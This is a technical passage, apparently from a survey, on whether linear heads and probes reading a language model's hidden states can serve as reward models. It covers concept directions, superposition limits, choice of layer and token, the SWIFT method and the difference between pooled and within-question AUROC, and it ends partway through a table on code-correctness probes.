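Intervention requires another vector, v, in the space of hidden states. It points from the hidden state of one context to that of another that differs only in how probable it makes the concept, such as from "He is the monarch of England, " to "She is the monarch of England, ". Park and colleagues prove that adding v to h raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" but doesn't change those of "king" against "roi", because gender and language can vary independently.

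They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, mostly grammatical forms, simple semantic relations and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between paired words lined up with the concept's average direction much better than the differences between random words. A French–Spanish direction computed only from word pairs also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. With the prompt "Long live the", adding enough of the gender vector made "queen" the most probable next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

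The direction u differs from a trained probe. If most French texts in the training data were about men, a probe for French could learn to rely on gender as well. The direction u avoids this because it comes from words that differ only in language. Park and colleagues therefore describe u as something like an ideal probe.

Developers usually have no such ideal to compute for a reward. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method covers only binary concepts that pairs of single tokens can express. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. But a valid proof and an invalid one can differ in many tokens, and no list of word pairs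 captures what makes one better. Developers have to learn the direction from labelled answers, along with the correlations in those labels.

### Why angles between directions can mislead

Next-token training depends on h and U only through the dot products U_v·h. Replacing every h with Ah and every U_v with A⁻ᵀU_v, where A is any invertible matrix and A⁻ᵀ is its transposed inverse, therefore leaves all the probabilities the same but generally changes angles and lengths.

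Suppose the hidden state has two entries and A doubles the first. A vector v = (1, 1) added to hidden states must then become (2, 1) to have the same effect, and a head w = (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores. Before the change, v and w point in the same direction. Afterwards their cosine similarity is 0.8, even though the model's outputs and the head's scores are the same.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that a claim about representations should state which transformations leave the representation essentially the same. Their criticism of current practice rests on the difference between a vector added to a hidden state and a head used to read one. The two transform differently, though software stores both as lists of d numbers. Researchers nevertheless compare them by cosine, or add a probe's weights to hidden states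 as if the weights were a difference of hidden states. Both practices assume a particular geometry, which next-token training does not determine.

Park and colleagues explicitly chose a geometry, weighting dot products between output vectors by the inverse of those vectors' covariance matrix so that concepts that can vary independently are nearly perpendicular. Lee and colleagues report that later work weakened this evidence by showing that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces.

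A reward head's scores don't depend on the geometry of the hidden states h, as long as the head's weights w change to compensate. Its training does depend on the geometry, because the penalty on ‖w‖² favours different heads after the hidden states are stretched. A small angle between a reward head and a known truth direction, for example, is therefore weak evidence that the head measures truth. The scores it gives to true and false answers are better evidence.

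### Why next-token training might produce directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives the main theoretical account. It uses a simplified model of language in which binary concepts determine the next token, and the context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next token may be "king" or "queen".

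They give two arguments for why the differences between paired words become parallel. In the simpler one, they assume that the model has learned the same log-odds of female against male in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are. Then (U_queen − U_king)·h equals (U_woman − U_man)·h for the hidden state h of each such context, so the two difference vectors can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of these hidden states. The assumption holds if concepts occur independently, which they seldom do in real text.

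The other argument concerns contexts that settle the gender. In these contexts, one word of each pair has a probability of zero, so training can always lower the loss by pushing the log-odds towards infinity. This is the same kind of problem as fitting a linear head to separable data, with the hidden states as the fixed data and the word differences as the weights. A theorem by Soudry and colleagues shows that gradient descent moves each word difference towards the maximum-margin direction. All pairs for a concept share the same data, so their word differences converge to the same direction.

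The proof assumes fixed hidden states, a simplified loss and only two contexts. In simulations without these restrictions, Jiang and colleagues still found linear representations, and some of the theory's predictions held in LLaMA-2. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) starts instead from a theorem about what next-token prediction can identify, and uses a single matrix to explain directions, steering and linear probing.

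Frequency in the training data may matter too. Lee and colleagues describe experiments in which the relation between a country and its capital was linear, but the relation between a company and its chief executive, which occur together less often, was not. If this holds generally, a quality that people rarely discuss is less likely to be represented linearly.

The theories of Park and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues apply only to the last hidden state, which is the input to the standard reward head. But they concern concepts that affect the next token. After a finished answer, that token is typically an end marker whether the answer is right or wrong, so the theories don't predict a direction for quality. Experiments also often find the clearest linear structure in middle layers, which nobody has fully explained.

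### How many features fit into one hidden state?

A language model probably needs to represent far more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions (typically 4,096). Under the superposition hypothesis, each feature i has a vector aᵢ, and the hidden state is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the feature's strength zᵢ. If only a few features are active at a time and their vectors are nearly perpendicular, the hidden state can represent many more features than it has dimensions.

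Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call this linear representation and distinguish it from linear accessibility, which requires that a linear head can recover each feature's strength. For example, suppose a hidden state has a single entry, to which politeness adds 1 and rhyme adds 2. Both features are linearly represented, and the entry's value (0, 1, 2 or 3) determines which of them a text has. But detecting politeness takes a nonlinear rule rather than a linear head, because politeness is present at 1 and 3 and absent at 0 and 2.

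With more dimensions, the obstacle is interference. A head bᵢ for feature i reads

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), summed over the other features j.

Ideally, bᵢ·aᵢ is 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ is 0 whenever j ≠ i. With more features than dimensions, some of these other products must be nonzero, and the resulting errors add up when several features are active.

Garg and colleagues ask how large d must be to store m features when at most k are active at once. With nonlinear decoding, d on the order of k·log(m/k) is enough, a classical result. With linear heads, d on the order of k²·log m is enough, and they prove that d cannot be much smaller. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the required width for nonlinear decoding and roughly quadruples it for linear heads. Adding a bias and an activation function to the heads hardly changes this.

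Their construction gives each feature a random vector with entries ±1/√d and reads it with the same vector. Suppose we want to store a million features and keep every reading error below 0.5. The proof guarantees that about 3,500 dimensions are enough if at most 4 features are active, and about 22,000 if at most 10 are. These figures cover the worst combination of features. In an ordinary combination, positive and negative errors mostly cancel. With d = 4,096 and 100 random features active at full strength, the typical error is only about 0.16. The worst combinations could still matter for a reward model, since picking the highest-scoring answers also favours those whose scores are raised by errors that add up.

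The best head for a feature can point in a different direction from the feature's own vector. If the vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not perpendicular, the head for "cat" can avoid interference from "happy" by being perpendicular to the "happy" vector, which tilts it away from the "cat" vector. Garg and colleagues show that a feature's head and vector can even be almost perpendicular if the vectors are allowed to be long.

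Capacity limits alone don't rule out a linear head for any particular reward. The bounds apply to reading all m features, but a reward head reads only one number, and a network could devote more capacity to an important feature than to the rest.

### Features that need more than one direction

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that do not break down into single directions. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A location, for example, might split into latitude and longitude. A circle doesn't split this way because each coordinate of a point on it constrains the other.

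To find such features, they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each hidden state by a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They then grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions. In GPT-2, this revealed circles on which the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each appear in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

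The researchers then tested whether models compute with these circles. On questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?", Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 of 144 right and Llama got 143. The researchers moved the hidden state at the word "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state did.

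A linear head can still use a feature that lies on a circle. The circle lies in a plane, and a linear map from the hidden state gives both coordinates, which is why Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in a broader sense. If the head's weight vector points towards Wednesday in that plane, Wednesday scores highest and the score falls with distance around the circle. But a head that reads only this plane can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, because no straight line divides the two groups. If a reward depended on such a grouping, the backbone would have to represent it outside the plane.

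It is unclear how common features like these are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and they couldn't tell whether few exist or their method missed others.

### Decodable, causally effective and used

A property is linearly decodable if a linear head predicts it on held-out data. A direction is causally effective if moving the hidden state along it changes the model's output in the expected way. The model uses a representation if its computation on ordinary inputs depends on that representation. Lee and colleagues criticise the literature for often confusing whether a representation forms with whether the model uses it. A probe alone can establish only that the representation forms.

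Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" move a day's position on the model's weekday circle towards the previous and the next day, which suggested that the circle also represents the time of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the position systematically, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

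They then moved the hidden state along the circle while the model predicted the hour a train would leave, and the prediction hardly changed. Moving it equally far off the circle, along the rest of the difference between late and early, changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the position on the circle is correlated with the time of day, but the model's predictions depend on something else.

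Even a causal effect does not prove that a model ordinarily uses a direction, because an intervention can produce hidden states that never occur otherwise. Gupta and colleagues checked about 33,000 passages of web text and found that the hidden states cluster around the seven days of the week and leave the arcs between them empty. A change in behaviour when a hidden state is moved halfway between Monday and Tuesday is therefore weak evidence about how the model processes real text.

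Decodability and causal effect are nevertheless related. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat by adding the mean difference between the hidden states of positive and negative examples. This method worked on average but failed for many behaviours. It was more reliable when the positive and negative examples were better separated along the added direction, and when the individual differences pointed in similar directions.

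A linear reward head only needs the answer's quality to be linearly decodable from the last hidden state. This information can be a by-product of earlier computation, and the head can read it whether or not the model uses it.

### When the right answer depends on the prompt

Suppose users want a list exactly when they ask for one. Let r be 1 if the prompt asks for a list and −1 if it doesn't, and let l be 1 if the answer is a list and −1 if it isn't. Assume the hidden state holds just these two numbers, both perfectly decodable. A linear head gives the score w_r·r + w_l·l + b.

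| Prompt | Score of a list | Score of plain prose | Condition for the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a list (r = 1) | w_r + w_l + b | w_r − w_l + b | w_l > 0 |
| Doesn't ask for one (r = −1) | −w_r + w_l + b | −w_r − w_l + b | w_l < 0 |

No weight w_l satisfies both conditions. The head can use the request in the prompt, but this adds the same amount to both answers' scores and cancels in the comparison. Neither more data nor a different loss would help as long as the head stays linear.

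Overall accuracy can hide the failure. If 80% of the training prompts ask for a list, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss gives w_l ≈ 0.69, so every list scores about 1.39 higher than prose. On test prompts with the same mix, pairwise accuracy is 80% overall, but 100% on prompts that ask for a list and 0% on the others.

The head succeeds once the hidden state also contains the product r·l, which is 1 when the answer matches the prompt and −1 when it doesn't. Any positive weight on the product then orders all pairs correctly. The backbone can compute the product easily, since r·l = |r + l| − 1 and two units of an ordinary feed-forward layer can compute an absolute value. A nonlinear head could also compute it. Alternatively, the head's weights can depend on the prompt, as Wang and colleagues do with their 19 scores.

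The same problem arises beyond lists whenever the hidden state is a sum of one part that depends only on the prompt and another that depends only on the answer. The prompt's part cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so a linear head ranks the same answers in the same order for every prompt. If it preferred "Canberra" to "Paris" for a question about Australia's capital, it would also prefer "Canberra" for a question about France's. A linear head can judge how well an answer fits the prompt only if the backbone has already combined the two in a way that isn't just a sum.

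A backbone may compute one such combination and not another, as a network trained on records of the board game Othello did. Lee and colleagues recount experiments in which linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. If we know whose turn it is, each property determines the other. With ownership and the player to move coded as ±1, a stone's colour is their product, just like r·l. The network had evidently made ownership linearly decodable, but not colour.

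The researchers could keep the linear account by redefining the feature. Someone building a reward model can't do this, because the labels determine what the head has to predict. The linear representation hypothesis makes a linear head plausible when the backbone already computes the property that the labels measure. It leaves open whether correctness, good style or human preference is such a property in a given model, and whether the information is still in the last hidden state at the end of the answer.

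## Which layer and which token should the head read?

A 32-layer transformer computes 33 vectors for every token, counting the initial embedding. A 400-token answer therefore has 13,200 hidden states, and the standard reward head reads only the last layer's vector for the last token. This default makes sense when developers train the head and backbone together, because the backbone can learn to put the relevant information there. A frozen backbone can't adapt, so anyone training a linear probe on one has to find out which layer and token already hold that information.

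### What the upper layers add

Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. Layer ℓ computes

h^ℓ = h^(ℓ−1) + a^ℓ + f^ℓ,

where a^ℓ comes from self-attention and f^ℓ from the feed-forward network. Leaving aside the final normalisation, a head on the top layer L therefore reads

w·h^L = w·h^ℓ + w·(everything that the layers above ℓ added).

Suppose a middle layer's vector already distinguishes sound proofs from flawed ones. The upper layers then add information for predicting the next token, such as whether the text stops here. To ignore these additions, the head's weight vector w has to point in a direction along which they hardly vary, and that direction may keep only part of the signal about soundness. Lower layers, on the other hand, may not yet have computed anything about the proof as a whole.

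*Layer by Layer* (2025) found that some intermediate layer beat the final one in nearly every task of a text embedding benchmark, with average gains between 2% and 16%. Those tasks don't involve rewards, and on text reward tasks the gap is usually smaller. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear classifier at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to tell correct from incorrect solutions in the MATH dataset, and accuracy was about 80% at every layer. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) used linear probes to detect wrong answers to numerical questions about company filings. In three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, AUROC rose from 0.67–0.70 at the embeddings to 0.76–0.79 about two-thirds of the way through the layers, then stayed level to the final layer.

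One sweep did find a large gap. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) reports the accuracy of a verifier that reads Mistral-7B at five different layers. When the selection also took into account how often each answer occurred, layer 20 beat the top layer by only 0.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 0.5 points on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro. When it relied on the highest single score, the gaps were 11.6 and 2.3 points. But on GSM8K the same verifier got 37% at layer 15, 50% at layer 20 and 32% at layer 25, which looks more like unstable training than like a good place to read. (In the vision-language reward probes of *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), depth also helped to determine which signals the head extracted, and *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) found that probes on judge models' activations agreed with people better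 than the judges' verdicts did on adversarial pairs.)

When scores vary this little across layers, which layer scores best means little. *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out that picking the maximum of a saturated curve amounts to breaking ties. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), AUROC peaked at layer 23 in both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on a broad plateau. A separate measure of how much information a probe can use peaked at layer 28 in the 4B model and layer 18 in the 8B model.

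A very low best layer is a warning sign. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained probes on the average hidden state at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and for GSM8K, layer 0, the token embeddings, did best on the validation data. A linear head on averaged embeddings gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed value and averages these values over the text. It ignores word order, so shuffling a proof's tokens wouldn't change its score. Low layers are enough for some properties. *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026) trained probes to detect which news sources a question names, and layers 1 to 4 worked best.

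Anyone who moves the head to a lower layer should fit a new w there. The usual head, as Nadaf notes, reads the vector after a final normalisation, and the scale and meaning of its entries can differ between layers.

### Why the final token need not summarise the answer

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises probes that read only the last token. For "Boston is in the US.", such a probe reads the hidden state at the full stop, so it depends on that state containing whatever the model computed about the statement's truth a few tokens earlier. Causal attention makes this possible, but next-token training gives no particular reason to expect it.

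Training a language model jointly with the reward head teaches the model to gather the information the head needs at the end marker. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, the scores of ordinary reward models become meaningful only near that marker. A general language model has not been trained this way.

Which token counts as the last also matters. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) removed end markers and any final full stop, so that the probe read the number, name or option letter that gave the answer. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites evidence that such answer tokens are better to read than the end of the text. Essays and poems have no answer token, and finding one in other free text requires the correct answer and often a second language model. The paper's substitute is the last token of the first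 sentence, which is easier to find, since models often state the answer early.

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, retrained a correctness detector for Qwen3.5-9B after removing different parts of the text from its input. Removing the answer's tokens lowered AUROC the most, but only by about 0.01 when the model answered from memory and 0.02 when it had retrieved passages to work from. Removing the question or the passages reduced it by at most 0.006. Hidden states at the question's tokens can't depend on the answer that follows, so much of the accuracy that remained without the answer probably came from recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong.

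Wang's results support this. On the FinQA dataset, a probe on the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.72, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for a probe on the average over the answer's tokens. The hidden state at the end of the prompt is identical for every answer to that prompt, so the signal it provides cannot help choose between them. Sweeps that pool different questions, including those of Wang and of Guo and colleagues, may therefore favour layers and tokens that are good for identifying hard questions.

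In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) avoided this issue by computing AUROC within each problem and then averaging. They sampled solutions to GSM8K problems from Qwen3-1.7B and read its hidden states either at the final token only or at the end of every reasoning step.

| Tokens read | Top layer | Top four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Final token | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| End of every step | 0.714 | 0.724 |

Reading extra layers helped about as much as reading extra tokens, and doing both helped slightly more. Accuracy in best-of-8 selection rose only from 86.1% to 86.9%, while the standard deviation between training runs was as high as 1.1 points. Li and Zhu's head is a small transformer with at least 2 million weights, so a linear head might gain a different amount from the extra vectors.

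When a model writes out a long chain of thought before answering, hidden states from the middle of it may reflect a mistake that the model later corrects. In Li and Zhu's tests on competition mathematics, a head on Qwen3-4B had a within-problem AUROC of 0.672 when it read the whole text and 0.884 when it read only the part after the thinking. For Qwen3-1.7B, the AUROC rose from 0.669 to 0.736.

### Asking for the verdict before reading it

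Another option is to append a question such as "Is this answer correct?" and read the hidden state at its last token. The next token should be "Yes" or "No", so to predict it the model must represent its verdict at that position. The log-odds of "Yes" against "No" are already a linear function of that hidden state, and a trained head can learn the same weights or better ones.

The question can also help where a linear head would otherwise fail. In the earlier example, users wanted a list only if they asked for one, so the head needed the product of two features, one from the prompt and one from the answer. Asking "Does the answer have the format that the user asked for?" makes the backbone more likely to compute that product. It makes sense to ask about whatever the labels measure.

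If the question comes directly after the answer, the model can reuse its cached computations and process only the question's own tokens, perhaps a dozen. A new prompt that repeats everything requires a second full pass. Wang used such a prompt to get the models' own True/False verdicts, which had an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.70 on FinQA. The trained probe did better without any question, but this shows only that the untrained readout was poor. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), small models' prompted judgements are also weak, falling well short of a larger model's. The paper keeps the evaluation prompt but trains linear probes on the resulting hidden states, and ranks combinations of layer and pooling by cross-validation.

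In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), models asked questions about their own unfinished solutions. The hidden states before and after the question together predicted eventual success better than either did alone, so it may be worth having the head read both.

### What the alternatives compute and cost

The table assumes 32 layers and d = 4,096, and it omits biases. T is the last token, and t runs over the answer's tokens.

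| What the head reads | Score | Trainable weights | Cost of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state | w·h_T at the top layer | 4,096 | One dot product |
| Middle layer, last token | w·h_T at layer ℓ | 4,096 | One dot product, and a separate judge can skip the layers above ℓ |
| All layers, last token | Σ w_ℓ·h_T, summed over layers | 135,168 | 33 dot products |
| Average over the answer | w·(mean of h_t) | 4,096 | A running sum |
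| Attention probe | Σ α_t(w·h_t), where α is the softmax of q·h_t | 8,192 | Two dot products per token |

Averaging keeps the score linear, because the mean of the tokens' scores equals the score of their mean vector. But it dilutes local evidence. If only one token in 400 reveals an error, that token's score gets a weight of only 1/400. Taking the maximum score over all tokens avoids this dilution but is sensitive to outliers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared such rules on sentences about companies' conduct. The last token worked best for environmental content, and taking the maximum of each vector entry across tokens worked best for social and governance content.

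An attention probe learns which tokens to read. Besides w, it has a query vector q, and tokens with a larger dot product q·h_t get more weight. The score is no longer linear in the hidden states, because the weights also depend on them. *ReLope* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, initialises q near zero so training starts from a plain average. Learned weights can concentrate on too few tokens. With *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), averaging did poorly, but softmax weights often settled on a single token.

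*InnerThoughts* (Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues, 2025) predicts the right option in multiple-choice questions from the hidden states of all layers of Llama 3 70B at the last token of the prompt. The predictor is nonlinear and has roughly 260,000 weights. It compresses each layer's 8,192 numbers to 32, mixes the layers, and then picks an option. Training needs one forward pass per question and no backward pass through the language model.

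| Benchmark | Model's own answer | Logistic regression, last state | Neural network, last state | InnerThoughts | Fine-tuning with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 36.5 | 44.1 | 43.5 | 47.2 | 48.5 |
| CosmosQA | 78.4 | 71.2 | 79.9 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| MMLU | 73.9 | 65.9 | 73.7 | 74.1 | 75.0 |
| MedMCQA | 83.6 | 81.5 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 89.8 |
| LogiQA | 64.3 | 60.8 | 65.0 | 66.6 | 69.3 |
| HellaSwag | 82.2 | 81.5 | 85.1 | 87.2 | 95.5 |

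Reading all layers scored 0.1 to 3.8 points higher than a neural network on the last state alone. The logistic regression on the last state did worse than the model's own answer on five of the six benchmarks, although the model also picks its answer with a linear readout of that state. A linear head could therefore have matched the model, so the problem must be in the fit, whether from overfitting, the penalty or a difference between training and test questions. Because the fit can fail in these ways, a poor probe result is weak evidence that the state lacks the information.

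### SWIFT: a score for every token

Guo and colleagues' own method goes furthest from the default. They first released it in 2025 as ELHSR and now call it SWIFT. For each token t of a solution, it joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector h_t and computes a reward and a gate:

r_t = w_r·h_t + b_r and g_t = σ(w_g·h_t + b_g).

The solution's score is the average of the rewards, weighted by the gates:

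R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t.

Guo and colleagues describe SWIFT as a linear model, but only each r_t and the gate before the sigmoid are linear in the hidden states. The full score R is nonlinear because it multiplies two functions of the hidden states and divides by a third. If a solution has two tokens with gates 0.9 and 0.1, raising a token's reward by 1 raises R by 0.9 for the first token and by only 0.1 for the second, and the gates differ from one solution to the next. If the gates were all equal, SWIFT would be an ordinary linear head on the hidden states averaged over tokens.

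For Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT's two weight vectors have 33 × 4,096 entries each, which makes 270,338 parameters with the biases. SWIFT has about 180,000 parameters for Llama-3.2-3B and about 300,000 for Ministral-8B. For each dataset, the researchers took 6,000 questions and sampled 8 solutions to each from the model whose answers they wanted to score. They labelled each solution as correct or incorrect and trained SWIFT on individual solutions with the logistic loss.

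The tests covered three mathematics datasets (MATH, GSM8K and AQuA-RAT), code comprehension, commonsense completions (HellaSwag) and coin-flip tracking, with 500 test questions each. The baselines were six public reward models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Eurus, Skywork, Starling, UltraRM, RLHFlow and Math-Shepherd. The researchers also fine-tuned Eurus with low-rank adapters on the same solutions as SWIFT. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after best-of-N selection, averaged over the three models and over N = 4, 16 and 64.

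| Task | Best of the six public models | Fine-tuned Eurus | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.9 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | 85.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AQuA-RAT | 70.2 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Code comprehension | 62.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag | 73.8 | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| Coin flips | 72.0 | 93.2 | 93.3 |

On MATH with Llama-3.1-8B, a single sample was correct 47.2% of the time, and the sample SWIFT chose from 64 was correct 62.6% of the time. The fairest comparison is with the fine-tuned Eurus, since the public reward models were not trained on solutions from the models being sampled. SWIFT's leads over the fine-tuned Eurus on GSM8K and coin flips are too small to mean much with 500 questions, but those on MATH and code are substantial. Eurus was fine-tuned with rank-4 adapters, so more thorough fine-tuning might have improved its results.

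Removing the gate lowered SWIFT's average on MATH from 57.5% to 54.8%, which was still above all the baselines. So a strictly linear score, read from all layers and averaged over tokens, was enough to beat much larger reward models on that dataset. Reading only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 of Llama-3.1-8B worked almost as well as reading all of them, with an average of 74.5% over the three mathematics datasets, compared with 74.6%.

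Guo and colleagues also trained SWIFT on the model's next-token scores instead of its hidden states, for use when only those scores are available. The scores are a linear function of the normalised top-layer state, so this version is close to SWIFT on the top layer alone. It reached 52.8% on MATH, 4.7 points below the hidden-state version. That gap is a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by reading only the top layer, though fitting weights to a whole vocabulary of scores may also be harder.

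SWIFT has few weights but needs a lot of data per solution. All the hidden states for a 400-token solution take up 108 megabytes at two bytes per number, so 48,000 such solutions would fill about 5 terabytes. Storing only the last hidden state of each solution would take up less than 400 megabytes in total.

### Choosing without inflating the result

Trying every layer and reporting the best one on the test benchmark exaggerates accuracy. Suppose all 32 layers have a true pairwise accuracy of 75% and the benchmark has 500 pairs. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 1.9 points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would look about 4 points better than it is. Layers of the same network share many errors, but even with a correlation of 0.8 the inflation is about 1.8 points, larger than most gaps between the best layer and the final layer. Trying several pooling rules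 at each layer increases the inflation.

The remedy is to choose using validation prompts, as Liu, Tang and Tung did when they chose layer 17, or to fix the choice in advance. Wang decided beforehand to average over the answer's tokens at two-thirds depth. That layer was the best in two of the three models, and in Llama-3.1-8B its AUROC was 0.013 lower than layer 16's.

### What to try first

A good start is to store six vectors per answer in a single pass: the last token's state and the average over the answer's tokens, each at half depth, two-thirds depth and the top layer. If the model generates reasoning before its answer, the average should leave out the reasoning tokens. For 20,000 answers and d = 4,096, the vectors take up about 1 gigabyte, and fitting six linear heads takes minutes on an ordinary computer. The heads should be compared by pairwise accuracy within prompts, so that telling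 hard questions from easy ones doesn't raise a head's score. If there is no validation data to spare, the average at two-thirds depth is a reasonable default.

The next thing to try is an appended question, which adds a few tokens per answer. An attention probe or SWIFT is worth the extra storage and computation only if it clearly beats the best of these simple heads on the validation prompts.

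## Can a linear head score correctness?

Researchers have trained linear probes to predict whether a language model answers trivia, mathematics and programming questions correctly, often with AUROCs above 0.8. Some of these probes would still be useless as reward models because they read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. They give every answer to the same question the same score, so they can't help choose between answers.

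A reward model needs to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same prompt. A probe applied after the finished answer can do this, but a high AUROC doesn't prove that it does, because the hidden state at that point still contains information about the question, which the probe could be using instead.

### What a pooled AUROC measures

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with five correct and five incorrect answers. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one gives 250,000 pairs, but in only 2,500 of them, or 1%, do both answers belong to the same question. The pooled AUROC is the share of all these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, so it depends almost entirely on comparisons between answers to different questions, which a reward model never has to make.

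When questions differ in difficulty, a score can get a high pooled AUROC just by recognising the hard ones. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the other half. A score that only separates these two groups of questions has a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Its within-question AUROC, computed only from pairs of answers to the same question, is 0.5, and using the score for best-of-N selection is no better than picking an answer at random.

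### Predicting success before the answer exists

Programming problems suit such studies because unit tests provide the labels. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. The model's first program passed the unit tests on 40% of the tasks. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

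To test how much the probe relied on prompt length, Di Cicco subtracted a linear fit on length from each entry of the hidden state and retrained the probe. The AUROC fell only to 0.842. The reported uncertainty of ±0.008 for the original probe comes from 50 random splits of the same 444 tasks, so it omits most of the variation that would come from using different tasks. A standard formula for samples of this size gives about ±0.035, which is still far smaller than the gap between the probe and the length baseline.

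Length is a weak baseline, though, because a problem's wording predicts its difficulty much better. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) also predicted success on LiveCodeBench, and compared linear probes with a linear model that uses only the words of the prompt and gives rare words more weight. For three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, AUROC was 0.81 to 0.91 for the probes, 0.83 to 0.86 for the word-based model, and only 0.59 to 0.64 for prompt length. The target was slightly different, since a task counted as solved if any of five programs passed, but the comparison suggests that much of the signal in Di Cicco's probe is also available from the problem's text without a language model.

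On mathematics, the probes beat the word-based model by a wider margin, for example 0.84 to 0.64 for a small Qwen model that answers without sampling. Lugoloobi and colleagues then varied how long GPT-OSS-20B reasoned before answering, and compared the linear probe with a small neural network on the same hidden states, all taken before the reasoning began. Each cell in the table lists the results for low, medium and high reasoning effort, in that order.

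| What the probe predicts | Measure | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the most common of five answers to a math problem is correct | AUROC | 0.78, 0.70, 0.64 | 0.79, 0.67, 0.76 |
| The success rate on a competition problem | Rank correlation | 0.58, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 |
| Whether any of five programs passes | AUROC | 0.71, 0.67, 0.69 | 0.65, 0.59, 0.64 |

The researchers suggest that with long reasoning the signal is still present but less linear. Their evidence is one comparison, 0.76 against 0.64, averaged over three datasets. One of these, the 2025 AIME competition, has only 30 problems, and the model got 92% of the answers right, which leaves few failures to learn from. The linear probe was ahead in seven of the nine comparisons. A simpler explanation for the linear probe's decline with long reasoning is that success then depends on computation that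 hasn't happened yet when the probe reads the state.

Lugoloobi and colleagues used predictions like these to choose which of several models should answer each problem in the MATH dataset. This approach matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

### Scoring finished programs

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, measured both kinds of accuracy. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b each wrote ten programs per problem in Python, C++ and Java, and the researchers labeled the programs by running tests. They then showed each model its own programs and asked for a one-word verdict on whether each was correct. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of this prompt. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on hidden states from when the model wrote the program, at the last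 token of either the code or the problem.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over languages. "New language" means the researchers trained the probe on programs in one language and tested it on another.

| Model and hidden state | Pooled | Within problem | Pooled, new language | Within problem, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, judging prompt | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.779 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-Coder, end of code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.795 | 0.627 |
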